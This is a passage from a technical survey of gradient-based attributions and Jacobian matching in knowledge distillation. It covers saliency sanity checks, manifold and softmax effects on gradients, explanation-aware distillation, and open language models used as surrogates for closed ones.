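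The improvement with few images is large enough to take seriously, although the table doesn't give the spread between runs. The table reports only accuracy, so it doesn't show how closely the student's Jacobian matched the teacher's. It also doesn't include a student trained to match the teacher's outputs on noisy images. If the equivalence held well in practice, such a student should have improved about as much without the extra backpropagation.

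### Transfer to a new task

Srinivas and Fleuret also tried the method when the teacher and student had different tasks. The teacher was a 34-layer ResNet trained to recognise the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The student, a nine-layer network of another design, had to sort about 6,000 photographs into 67 kinds of indoor scene. They trained the student on the scene photographs with two sets of outputs, one to predict the scene labels and one to imitate the teacher on the ImageNet classes.

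The teacher never trained on the scene photographs, so it isn't obvious that imitating it on them should help. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that the average mismatch between student and teacher on ImageNet can't exceed the largest mismatch on the scenes plus an amount that grows with the distance between the two datasets. By this argument, imitating the teacher on the scenes also passes on some of what it learned from ImageNet. The proof supports the method only loosely, because training lowers the average mismatch on the scenes rather than the largest.

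When Srinivas and Fleuret tried to match the Jacobians of the outputs, training did not reduce the mismatch at all. They instead used *attention maps*, which Zagoruyko and Komodakis had also used for transfer. An attention map is the sum of the squared values of a hidden layer's feature maps at each position. Networks of different designs often have layers with the same number of positions, so their maps can be compared. Srinivas and Fleuret smoothed the teacher's map, picked its largest value, and matched the gradient of that value with respect to the image, using the normalised loss. The table shows percentage accuracy on the scenes, averaged over two runs.

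| What the student learned from | 5 images per class | 25 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 11.64 | 35.19 | 59.33 |
| Labels and outputs | 17.08 | 45.08 | 65.22 |
| The same, with Jacobians | 17.88 | 45.26 | 66.04 |
| Labels, outputs and attention maps | 16.53 | 46.01 | 67.24 |
| The same, with Jacobians | 18.02 | 47.31 | 67.31 |
| Labels, after training on ImageNet | 25.93 | 57.65 | 71.42 |

Matching Jacobians helped in every column, but by 1.5 points at most, and with two runs the smallest differences could easily be chance. The last row is for a student that had itself been trained on ImageNet, and no form of imitation came close to its performance when images were scarce.

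Srinivas and Fleuret also tested how the choice of layer affects the results, using 10 images per class. At the shallowest layer, training reduced the Jacobian loss by 25.88%, and the student reached an accuracy of 22.39%. At successively deeper layers, the loss fell by 15.59%, 11.55% and 1.25%. Accuracy at the deepest layer was 20.03%, compared with 20.30% for training on labels alone with the same number of images, so matching there didn't improve accuracy. They suspect that the training signal fades as the second round of backpropagation carries it through many layers, but they don't test this.

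Even in the best case, training reduced the mismatch by only 25.88%, leaving about three quarters of it. If the two gradients were nearly perpendicular at the start, as random vectors in a high-dimensional space are, the normalised loss started near 2. A reduction of 25.88% then corresponds to a cosine of about 0.26, and one of 1.25% to a cosine of about 0.01. The matching also covered only the first few layers, so it left the derivatives of the class scores unconstrained. Training a student to match its teacher's Jacobian therefore doesn't guarantee that the two Jacobians agree.

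### Later work

Adding noise to the inputs could match Jacobians without the second round of backpropagation. *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) argues that Gaussian noise does this badly for images. Real images lie on or near a *data manifold*, a set with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible pixel values, and most random directions lead away from it. With 3,072 inputs, a random step is also almost perpendicular to the gradient, and it typically changes the output about 55 times less than a step of the same length along the gradient.

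Nam and colleagues moved each image along the gradient of a random mixture of the teacher's outputs, then trained the student to match the teacher's outputs on the new image. The teacher consisted of several networks, and the student had the same number of subnetworks, which shared most of their weights. Measured by the cosine between Jacobians on CIFAR-10, students trained with Gaussian noise matched the teacher hardly better than students trained with plain distillation, but moving images along the teacher's gradient clearly improved the match.

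With four networks in the teacher, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 80.51% for plain distillation, 80.39% with Gaussian noise and 81.88% with gradient steps. On CIFAR-10, where the Jacobians were measured, all three methods had accuracies of 93.9% to 94.0%. A student can therefore match the teacher's Jacobian more closely without becoming more accurate, although the closer match did come with somewhat better predicted probabilities.

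Steps along the teacher's gradient only test directions in which the teacher is sensitive, so they can miss directions in which only the student is. For example, if a one-output teacher has the gradient $(1,0)$ and the student has $(1,5)$, a small step along $(1,0)$ changes both outputs equally and doesn't reveal the student's strong sensitivity to the second input. Gaussian noise would eventually reveal it, but inefficiently.

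Jafari and colleagues consider matching full Jacobians impractical and use derivatives only to find new training inputs. They move each input along the gradient of $\lVert S(x)-T(x)\rVert^2$ to increase the disagreement between the student $S$ and the teacher $T$, then train the student on the teacher's outputs there. On MNIST handwritten digits, a student with five hidden units reached 87.62% accuracy without a teacher, 88.04% with distillation on randomly perturbed images, and 91.45% with their method. However, for a single output with difference $d=S(x)-T(x)$, the gradient is $2d\,\nabla d$, which is zero wherever the outputs agree, so the method doesn't move inputs where the two networks have the same value but different slopes.

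*Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (2023) also matches gradients through outputs. It randomly perturbs each input twice and trains the student to match the difference between the teacher's two outputs. To first order, that difference is the Jacobian times the difference between the perturbations, so training doesn't need a second round of backpropagation. With squared errors and independent Gaussian noise, this also removes the term that Srinivas and Fleuret overlooked. If the networks differ by $d(x)=x^2$, the average squared mismatch at $x=1$ is $2(4\sigma^2+2\sigma^4)$, where the 4 multiplying $\sigma^2$ is the correct squared slope. But a constant gap between the networks cancels out, so the student still has to match the outputs separately.

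Most distillation still matches only outputs. This can cause trouble when someone uses the student's derivatives. *Inverse Design for Conditional Distribution Matching* (2026) does so by optimising through SDXL-Lightning, an image generator distilled from SDXL-Base. In two cases, the student's outputs were about equally far from the teacher's, with normalised gaps of 0.67 and 0.92, but the Jacobian gaps were 1.03 and 182.5. Among 100 prompts, 16 were outliers like the second case, with no obvious pattern. This may be because the two generators produce visibly different pictures for these prompts, so each computes its gradient around a different image.

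## Networks that agree in their outputs and differ in their gradients

SDXL-Lightning only approximates its teacher's outputs, so we should expect some gap between their Jacobians. But two networks can have very different gradients even if their outputs agree exactly on all the data. One reason is that the data may never vary in some directions, so agreement on the data doesn't constrain the networks' slopes in those directions. Another is that the matching outputs may be probabilities, which don't determine the logits that people usually differentiate.

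### Directions in which the data never vary

Suppose each input has two features, and $x_2=0$ in all the data. The functions $x_1$ and $x_1+10x_2$ then agree on every example. Their gradients are $(1,0)$ and $(1,10)$, and the cosine between them is

$$\frac{1\times 1+0\times 10}{1\times\sqrt{101}}\approx 0.10 .$$

According to their gradients, the first function depends only on $x_1$ and the second mostly on $x_2$. Both gradients are correct. They differ because a gradient includes the effect of changing $x_2$, which is constant in the data.

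Training needn't remove the difference. If someone fits $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ by gradient descent, every update to $w_2$ is proportional to $x_2$, which is always 0, so $w_2$ keeps its random starting value unless a penalty on large weights shrinks it towards 0. Two networks with different random starts can therefore end up with different gradients. This may partly explain why attribution maps correlated so weakly across the electrocardiogram classifiers mentioned earlier.

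Images lie near a data manifold, so many combinations of pixels hardly vary across a set of photographs, even though few individual pixels are constant. The directions in which one can move slightly from an image and stay on the manifold form the *tangent space* at that image. If two networks agree everywhere on the manifold, their derivatives along these directions also agree, because those derivatives depend only on values on the manifold. Their derivatives in all other directions can differ. For images with 1,024 pixels on a 10-dimensional manifold, the two gradients must match in 10 independent directions but can differ in the remaining 1,014. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved that models can agree on all the data and still give very different gradient explanations.

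The same paper proposes projecting each explanation onto the tangent space as a remedy. In the example, this turns both gradients into $(1,0)$, so their cosine becomes 1. The projected gradient shows how the score responds to the kinds of variation found in the data, which is often what a user wants. But if $x_2$ starts to vary after a change of camera, the two functions will behave very differently, and only the full gradients can be used to predict this. Projection also makes a comparison of two networks less informative. If their outputs agree on the whole manifold, their projected Jacobians must agree too, so comparing the projected Jacobians only adds a check on behavior between the tested examples.

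Gradient times input gives $x_2$ an attribution of 0 for both functions, but only because the constant value of $x_2$ is 0. If $x_2$ were always 1 and the second function were $x_1+10(x_2-1)$, gradient times input would give $x_2$ an attribution of 0 for the first function and 10 for the second. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros would give the same attributions, because that baseline lies off the data, where the functions differ. A baseline with $x_2=1$ would give $x_2$ an attribution of 0 for both.

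### Do gradients lie along the data?

In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) measure how much of an attribution lies in the tangent space. To get a manifold with known tangent directions, they train an autoencoder, which compresses each image to a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. The images it can produce form a manifold, and the derivatives of the reconstruction with respect to those numbers give the tangent directions. They then train a classifier on images from this manifold, project each attribution onto the tangent space, and divide the length of the projection by the length of the whole attribution.

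The result is 1 for an attribution that lies entirely in the tangent space and about $\sqrt{k/d}$ for a random vector, where $k$ is the dimension of the manifold and $d$ is the number of pixels. With $k=10$ and $d=1{,}024$, as in one of their handwritten-digit datasets, $\sqrt{k/d}$ is about 0.1.

On all six image datasets, which included chest X-rays and retinal photographs, the plain gradient had a larger share in the tangent space than a random vector. Its share was always smaller than those of the other three methods tested, which were gradient times input, integrated gradients and *SmoothGrad*, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. None of those three was consistently the best. Bordt and colleagues also found that a network can generalise well without aligned gradients. Ordinary training worsened the gradient's alignment as the network fitted the labels more closely,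 and training on adversarially altered images improved it.

Bordt and colleagues propose alignment with the tangent space as a necessary condition for a meaningful explanation. A user study gives this some support, since participants judged the tangent part of digit attributions to be more structured than the remainder. But this is evidence of plausibility, not of faithfulness. The gradient $(1,10)$ from the example has only a tenth of its length in the tangent space, yet it describes its function correctly. For digits, multiplying by the input may also raise the tangent share almost automatically, because it sets the attribution to 0 on the black background, where the images seldom vary. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that many tangent directions have nothing to do with the classifier's decision.

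Other evidence suggests caution about plain gradients. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) used four image benchmarks to test the assumption that large gradients mark the features that distinguish the classes. Their results suggest that this assumption can fail badly in ordinarily trained classifiers.

### The same probabilities from different logits

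The softmax turns logits $f_1,\dots,f_C$ into probabilities:

$$p_i(x)=\frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}} .$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels. The probabilities stay the same, but the gradient of every logit changes by $\nabla g(x)$. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that $g$ can be any function, so the gradient of a logit can be anything too.

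For example, suppose a two-class classifier has logits $x_1$ and 0. Adding $10x_2$ to both changes the gradient of the first logit from $(1,0)$ to $(1,10)$, the same two gradients as in the previous example. This time the output probabilities agree at every possible input, so if $x_2$ varies in the data, projecting onto the tangent space doesn't help.

It does help to differentiate something that $g$ can't affect. The difference between the two logits is $x_1$ in both versions, so its gradient is $(1,0)$ in both. The same is true of log-probabilities, because

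$$\nabla\log p_i=\nabla f_i-\sum_j p_j\nabla f_j ,$$

and $g$ adds $\nabla g$ to the first term and to the weighted average that follows it. Attribution patching with the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" is therefore safe from this problem, whereas Grad-CAM and TCAV usually differentiate a single logit and are not.

Both remedies have drawbacks. A logit difference requires the user to choose a rival class. Log-probabilities avoid that choice, but their gradient for the predicted class is close to zero when the network is confident, for the same reason that the gradient of the classification loss is close to zero in attention transfer. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that small random variations between training runs can then dominate the gradient.

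They conclude that individual logits and their gradients are meaningless on their own. This seems too strong, since the network computes the logit and the gradient correctly describes its slope. Ordinary training also tends not to create a large $g$. The derivatives of the classification loss with respect to the logits sum to zero, so without a penalty on the weights, gradient descent never changes the average of the last layer's weight vectors. With 1,000 classes, the average of the random starting vectors is about 1/32 as long as a single vector, so the part that all the logits share probably stays small.

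Logits can also work better in practice. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that attributions for logits gave better localisation than attributions for probabilities, both for gradient-based methods and for methods that integrate gradients. For plain gradients, logits should also give better localisation than log-probabilities, because at any one input the gradients of $p_i$ and $\log p_i$ differ only in length.

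### Why gradient maps look sensible at all

Gradient maps of real classifiers tend to highlight objects, which is puzzling if the gradient of a logit could be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also act as a rough model of what images look like. One can treat $e^{f_i(x)}$, up to a constant factor, as the probability density of images of class $i$. The gradient of the logit then points towards images more typical of that class. They hypothesize that the maps look sensible to the extent that this implicit density resembles the real distribution of images.

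To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. One version used *score matching*, which penalises

$$\mathrm{tr}(H_i)+\tfrac12\lVert\nabla f_i\rVert^2 ,$$

where $H_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the logit for the correct class. A low value means that the logit is nearly flat at the training image and curves downwards around it, as a density does at a peak. Another version penalised only the size of the gradient, and a third did the opposite of score matching by pushing $\mathrm{tr}(H_i)$ up to a fixed limit.

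To check the implicit densities, Srinivas and Fleuret started from random inputs and changed them step by step to raise a chosen logit. They then measured how often a separately trained classifier assigned the results to the intended class.

| Training | Test accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Penalty on the gradient | 76.60% | 80.07% |
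| Opposite of score matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |

One experiment tested the explanations by replacing the pixels with the smallest gradients with the image's mean value and measuring how much accuracy remained. The networks trained with score matching or the gradient penalty kept the most accuracy, and the network trained in the opposite way kept the least. The networks that did best might simply be more robust to altered pixels, so a second experiment used each network's gradients to choose the pixels but always used the ordinary network to classify the result. Gradients from the score-matched and penalised networks were better than the ordinary network's own gradients at identifying which pixels were unimportant to it.

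The experiments support part of the hypothesis, since making the implicit density better or worse did the same to the maps. They don't explain why ordinary networks have sensible maps. The ordinary network's implicit density was poor, as it assigned higher probability to noisy images than to real ones, and Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why training should align the density with the data.

The second experiment also casts doubt on the pixel test. A network's own gradients describe its slopes exactly, so another network's gradients can't describe them more faithfully. The test may mostly give high scores to maps that identify background pixels, which most good classifiers don't need.

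### What equal Jacobians leave open

Two networks can have equal Jacobians and still differ in their outputs. If their Jacobians are equal throughout a region, the difference between their outputs has zero derivative there, so it can't change along any path within the region. If every two points in the region can be joined by such a path, the outputs differ by a constant.

Real data may instead fall into separate clusters. Suppose one function is 0 everywhere, and another is 0 up to $x=1$, rises to 5 at $x=2$ and stays at 5. If all the data lie below 1 or above 2, the two functions have the same derivative at every data point, but their values differ by 5 in the upper cluster.

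Adding a constant to a logit can change the predicted class even within one cluster. A classifier with logits $z(x)$ and 0 for classes 1 and 2 has the same Jacobian as one with logits $z(x)+5$ and 0. Where $z=-2$, the first classifier predicts class 2, while the second predicts class 1. The gradients of their log-probabilities do differ. For class 1, the gradient is $(1-p_1)\nabla z$, and at $z=0$ the factor $1-p_1$ is 0.5 for the first classifier and about 0.007 for the second.

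Two networks can also have equal Jacobians but compute the function by different internal mechanisms. Suppose one network passes $x$ through a single hidden unit and outputs it unchanged. Another has two hidden units with the values $3x$ and $-2x$, and outputs their sum. Both compute $x$ with a slope of 1 everywhere. But setting the first hidden unit to zero changes the output to 0 in the first network and to $-2x$ in the second. An input attribution method can't distinguish the two networks if it satisfies the condition of Sundararajan and colleagues that networks computing the same function get the same attributions. Checking whether a student reaches the teacher's answers by the same steps requires comparing their hidden layers and deciding which parts correspond.

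### Scrambling the network

If a network changes what it computes, its explanations should change too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* after noticing that an edge detector, which involves no network, produces pictures much like some saliency maps.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaces the weights of the last layer with random numbers, then those of the layer below as well, and so on down to the input, recomputing the saliency map each time. A map that hardly changes can't be showing what the network has learned. A second test compares the maps of a network trained on the true labels with those of a network trained on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them.

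"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" applied the tests to Inception V3 and to smaller networks trained on images of digits and clothing. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. *Guided backpropagation*, which discards negative derivatives at each ReLU during the backward pass, gave almost the same maps no matter how much of the network was randomized.

With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird in the input image remained visible in the maps after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The rank correlation between the old and new maps stayed high for absolute values, but with signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. To see how this can happen, suppose the input is $(10, 1, 0.1)$ and the gradient changes from $(0.5,-1,1)$ to $(-1,0.6,0.8)$. Gradient times input then changes from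 $(5,-1,0.1)$ to $(-10,0.6,0.08)$. The absolute values keep the same order, so their rank correlation is 1, while the signed values have a rank correlation of $-1$. Most of the visible pattern comes from the input, which hasn't changed.

It seems right to include the sign, since it shows whether a feature counts for or against the class. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports this. When the multiplication by the input was left out, all methods that use unmodified backpropagation responded to random weights, and the rank correlation fell close to zero after randomizing only the last layer.

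### What the test measures

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images affects the result. An image of a digit contains only the digit, so a trained network and a random one might both respond mainly to it, and a good method would then give similar maps for both. So they built tasks with a known answer. In one, each image showed a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle, and one network had to name the digit and another the added shape. In another, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label.

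On these tasks, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object for the trained networks, and both gave different maps for random ones. Guided backpropagation therefore does depend on the network, contrary to what the original results had suggested. This doesn't show that the method is informative about ordinary photographs with a single object, where it had failed. Yona and Greenfeld also rely largely on looking at example maps, although knowing the correct answer makes this less risky than usual. They conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between the existing methods.

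Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. One problem is that a method that returned fresh random numbers each time would get nearly the best possible score, because its maps would never resemble each other. Plain gradients of deep ReLU networks look rather like noise, which may partly explain their good scores.

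Another problem is that scrambling the upper layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no upper layers can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after the scrambling. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a unit with random weights receives two groups of inputs, equal in number, with one group ten times as strong as the other. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution exceeds it only about 3% of the time. In ResNets, skip connections also carry activations past the scrambled weights. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one layer of a ResNet-34, the new logits were still clearly correlated with the original ones.

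Binder and colleagues also compared the scrambling test with one that blurs the highest-ranked parts of an image and measures how fast the prediction falls. In the blurring test, guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. This is weaker evidence for its faithfulness than it looks, because blurring the object would lower almost any classifier's prediction, and a method can find the object without describing the network. The borrowed gradients of Srinivas and Fleuret did well in a similar test. Binder and colleagues note that blurred images are somewhat implausible inputs, and they accept that an explanation should change when the network does. They advise using scrambling only as a yes-or-no check.

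Whether attribution maps appear to change can depend on the similarity measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) scrambled the last three layers of an image classifier and recomputed the maps of a method called SplitLRP. Between the original and recomputed maps, the rank correlation was about 1.00 and the similarity of edge patterns about 0.99, which suggests no change, but a measure of structural similarity fell to between 0.45 and 0.56.

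*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes passing these tests as necessary but not sufficient. One reason is that the tests detect only methods that respond too little to the network. The softmax example shows the opposite fault, in which the gradient of a logit changes completely even though every probability stays the same.

### Rough gradients and smooth surrogates

People often call gradient maps "noisy", but a gradient has no measurement error. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that the graininess comes from the network itself. The slope of a ReLU network jumps wherever two of its linear pieces meet. To measure graininess, they split a map into spatial frequencies, as one splits a sound into tones, and compute its *expected frequency*,

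$$\mathrm{EF}=\int \omega\,S(\omega)\,d\omega ,$$

where $S(\omega)$ is the strength of the map's pattern at frequency $\omega$. Fine-grained maps have more of their strength at high frequencies.

They then trained networks that differed only in how sharply the activation function bends, from a ReLU blurred with a Gaussian to nearly the ordinary ReLU. On clothing images, CIFAR-10 and photographs at two resolutions, with ten random initializations each, the expected frequency of the plain gradient rose on average as the bend got sharper. The explanation method stayed the same, so this is good evidence that sharp bends cause at least part of the graininess.

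The more common approach is to keep the network and smooth the explanation. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over inputs with added noise $\xi$, and

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[\nabla f(x+\xi)\big]=\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[f(x+\xi)\big] .$$

SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of the original function blurred by the noise. For the saturating function $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x=2$, noise with a standard deviation of 1 gives a slope of about 0.16, because about 16% of the noisy inputs land below 1, where the function rises. This suggests that the feature matters further away, but the original function's slope at 2 is 0.

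Smoothing also makes gradients easier to compare between networks. If the outputs of two networks differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at every input, Stein's identity implies that their smoothed slopes in any direction differ by at most about $0.8\,\varepsilon/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The ripple $0.01\sin(1000x)$ from earlier changes the plain derivative by as much as 10, but with $\sigma=0.1$ it changes the smoothed derivative by at most 0.08. Smoothing doesn't help when the data never vary in some direction, because the noise moves inputs off the data, where the networks' outputs differ. For example, the smoothed gradient of $x_1+10x_2$ is still $(1,10)$.

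Mehrpanah and colleagues measure the faithfulness lost by smoothing as an *explanation gap*, the difference in expected frequency between the original and the surrogate. This puts graininess and faithfulness on the same scale and, unlike tests that remove pixels, doesn't require choosing a baseline. But it only measures how much fine detail the smoothing has removed. Shifting a map sideways, with wraparound at the edge, would leave its expected frequency unchanged, so the gap would be zero even though the map would highlight the wrong pixels. A small gap therefore doesn't establish faithfulness, though a large one is a reason for suspicion. Training with a smoother activation function removes the need for a surrogate, but the resulting gradients explain the new network, not a ReLU network already in use.

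## Do students and surrogates that copy outputs also copy attributions?

A student can in principle match its teacher's outputs and still have different gradients. But students often learn from the same images as their teachers and have a similar design, so they might end up with similar attributions anyway, and to some extent they do. *Good Teachers Explain* (Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that found that a distilled student's Grad-CAM maps resemble the teacher's more than an independently trained network's maps do. It also cites work that found that a student can be about as accurate as its teacher and still compute a noticeably different function.

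The same question matters to people who study an open language model to learn about a closed one. It also matters for concept explanations, which stand in for part of a network.

### Adding the explanation to the loss

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues train the student to copy the teacher's explanations as well. To the usual distillation loss $\mathcal{L}_{KD}$, which penalises differences between the two networks' predicted probabilities, they add a second term:

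$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{KD} + \lambda\,\big(1-\cos(E_T(x),E_S(x))\big).$$

$E_T(x)$ and $E_S(x)$ are the teacher's and student's attribution maps for the class the teacher predicts, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the new term. For ordinary networks, the maps come from Grad-CAM.

This constrains the student much less than Jacobian matching does. The Grad-CAM map has 7 by 7 entries, while the gradient of one logit with respect to a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. The student's evidence for the class therefore has to come from the same parts of the image as the teacher's, but its sensitivity to individual pixels is unconstrained. In a ResNet, the derivatives in Grad-CAM are the last layer's weights, up to a constant. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues replaced Grad-CAM with an older method that uses these weights directly, accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points.

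Under one proposal, a faithful student should agree with the teacher's predictions, rely on the same input features as the teacher, and give explanations that keep the properties of the teacher's explanations.

Like Jacobian matching, the new term helps with the first requirement mainly when training images are scarce. With 50 ImageNet images per class, a ResNet-18 student trained with the term agreed with its ResNet-34 teacher on 61.7% of test images, compared with 55.5% for ordinary distillation. With the full training set, the figures were 81.6% and 81.2%.

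Parchami-Araghi and colleagues test the second requirement with a misleading cue. In their training pictures, every land bird appears in front of land and every water bird in front of water. The teacher had learned, with extra guidance, to rely on the bird, but a student can copy the teacher's outputs on these pictures just as well by using the background. The table shows the results on test pictures with the backgrounds swapped.

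| Student | Accuracy, outputs only | Accuracy, with maps | Agreement, outputs only | Agreement, with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 20.5% | 32.2% | 55.5% | 64.4% |
| EfficientNet | 27.5% | 37.8% | 59.0% | 68.7% |
| MobileNet | 22.3% | 36.0% | 57.0% | 68.2% |
| ShuffleNet | 23.1% | 37.0% | 57.1% | 68.6% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the students trained on outputs alone must have relied largely on the background. Matching the maps raised accuracy by 10 to 14 points, which is good evidence that the maps contain information the outputs lack. But the students still got more than 60% of these pictures wrong. Part of this error comes from the teacher, which got only 61.2% of them right. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also used validation pictures that included swapped backgrounds to choose among training runs, and someone unaware of the background cue wouldn't have such pictures.

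The test of the third requirement used two teachers. One had learned to keep its attributions inside the box around an object, and the other to cover as much of the box as possible. The first teacher scored 75.7 for staying inside the box. Its student scored 60.1 after ordinary distillation and 71.1 with matched maps. Matching the maps also lowered the student's coverage score from 31.6 to 24.8, closer to the teacher's poor score of 21.3. If the student had only become better at locating objects, both scores should have improved, so it seems to have copied its teacher's attributions.

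Even an attribution pattern that comes from a network's design can transfer to a student. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so as the image shifts, its attributions change and return to a similar form every 16 pixels. A convolutional teacher's attributions did so every 4 pixels. When a transformer learned to match that teacher's attribution maps, its own attributions also came to return to a similar form every 4 pixels.

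### Matching only what the task uses

Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces*, don't compare explanations during training at all. Their method, SubDistill, is for a student that needs only a few of the teacher's classes, such as types of truck. It matches hidden layers, but only the part of each teacher layer that matters for those classes. If $a_T$ and $a_S$ are the activations of teacher and student, with means $\mu_T$ and $\mu_S$, the loss at a layer is

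$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert V(a_S-\mu_S)-U^{\top}(a_T-\mu_T)\big\rVert^2 .$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that select the relevant part of the teacher's layer. $V$ can rotate or reflect the student's activations but can't stretch them, so the student has to learn any part of the match that a rotation or reflection can't provide.

Chormai and colleagues use derivatives to choose $U$. For each image, they take the gradient of the margin between the teacher's two highest logits. They then look for directions in which the activations vary a lot, the gradient is large, or the product of the two (gradient times input) is large.

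Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated units. The first has a variance of 100, but the margin doesn't depend on it. The second has a variance of 1, and the margin has a constant slope of 1 with respect to it. The first unit has 99% of the variance and none of the squared gradient, while the second has 1% of the variance and all of the squared gradient. With the recommended settings, the method in effect adds these shares, because the product term averages to zero here. It scores the second unit higher, by 1.01 to 0.99. Principal component analysis (PCA), which uses only variance, would rank the first unit higher.

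SubDistill students were usually more accurate than those of rival methods, sometimes by a wide margin. For trucks, a small mobile network reached 89.1% accuracy with SubDistill, compared with 76.7% when it was trained only to match outputs.

Chormai and colleagues then compared the heatmaps of a ResNet-18 teacher and much narrower ResNet-18 students on one task, telling wading birds apart. They used layer-wise relevance propagation to attribute the margin to 8-by-8-pixel patches. The SubDistill student's attributions correlated more strongly with the teacher's than did those of students trained on outputs alone or with VKD, another method that matches layers. The gap widened when the training set shrank from 80% to 25% of the available images. The students ranked in the same order under integrated gradients and a Shapley-value method.

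This suggests that matching internal layers also makes a student's attributions more like the teacher's, even without training on the attributions. But the SubDistill students were also more accurate than the two students they were compared with, and that alone could make their heatmaps more like the teacher's. It's also unclear whether using gradients to choose $U$ is responsible. Using PCA instead changed accuracy by at most two points, and improved it in one task, but Chormai and colleagues didn't report heatmaps for that version.

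### Coarse maps and fine maps

An attribution map can be faithful at one level of detail but not at another. Czufarow and Babin (2026), in *Transferring Visual Explanations*, distilled three teachers into four students by ordinary output matching and measured what share of each student's map fell inside the outlines of objects. They used Grad-CAM for a coarse map and guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by guided backpropagation, for a fine one. The ranges in the table cover different teachers.

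| Student | Coarse, before | Coarse, after | Fine, before | Fine, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 0.063 | 0.082–0.083 | 0.228 | 0.183–0.187 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.069 | 0.070–0.075 | 0.159 | 0.123–0.125 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.086 | 0.070–0.077 | 0.045 | 0.059–0.060 |
| Small transformer, convolutional teachers | 0.052 | 0.073–0.079 | 0.069 | 0.084–0.087 |
| Small transformer, large transformer as teacher | 0.052 | 0.100 | 0.069 | 0.032 |

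Czufarow and Babin conclude that distillation transfers the location of a network's attributions more readily than their fine structure. They add that convolutional students lose fine detail while the transformer improves on every measure, but their results don't fit this claim. The fine score rose for EfficientNet-B0, which is convolutional, and the small transformer lost more than half of its fine score when it learned from a large transformer.

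The students divide more neatly by activation function. Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass only at ReLUs, which ResNets and MobileNetV4 have and the other students don't, so the fine scores may measure different things in the two groups. Guided backpropagation is also a questionable measure, because its maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network's weights.

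The scores also compare each student with the outlines of objects, not with its teacher. A student can therefore lower its score by copying its teacher faithfully, and this may have happened with the two transformers. The large transformer and its student both scored 0.100 on the coarse measure and 0.032 on the fine one, an exact match that would be worth checking for an error. The other students show little sign of copying fine detail. The three teachers' fine scores ranged from 0.032 to 0.339, but the ResNet-34 students all scored between 0.183 and 0.187.

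Even the coarse improvement is uncertain. In a second experiment, Czufarow and Babin list the undistilled ResNet-34 with a coarse score of 0.0915 instead of 0.063. A distilled score of 0.083 is about a third higher than 0.063 but about a tenth lower than 0.0915. The fine score falls relative to either baseline. The second experiment also varied how much the training loss depended on the teacher's outputs rather than the true labels. With 90% of the weight on the teacher, the coarse score fell by 16% and the fine score by 21%. With 10%, the coarse score rose by 4% and the fine score fell by 8%. The claim that the ResNet student loses fine detail is therefore fairly well supported, but the claim that coarse maps survive depends on the settings and the baseline.

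### Open language models as stand-ins for closed ones

Researchers can't compute gradients in a language model available only through a company's interface, so they often study an open model that wasn't trained to imitate the closed one and hope that the findings carry over. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measure how much carries over, using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

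Most of their tests use questions with a yes-or-no answer and a passage to read. The score is the *log-odds*, $\ell(x)=\log P(\text{yes})-\log P(\text{no})$, which is a difference of two logits. An interface that reveals the probabilities of the likeliest tokens is enough to compute it. (The Claude and GPT-5 families reveal none, so the study leaves them out.)

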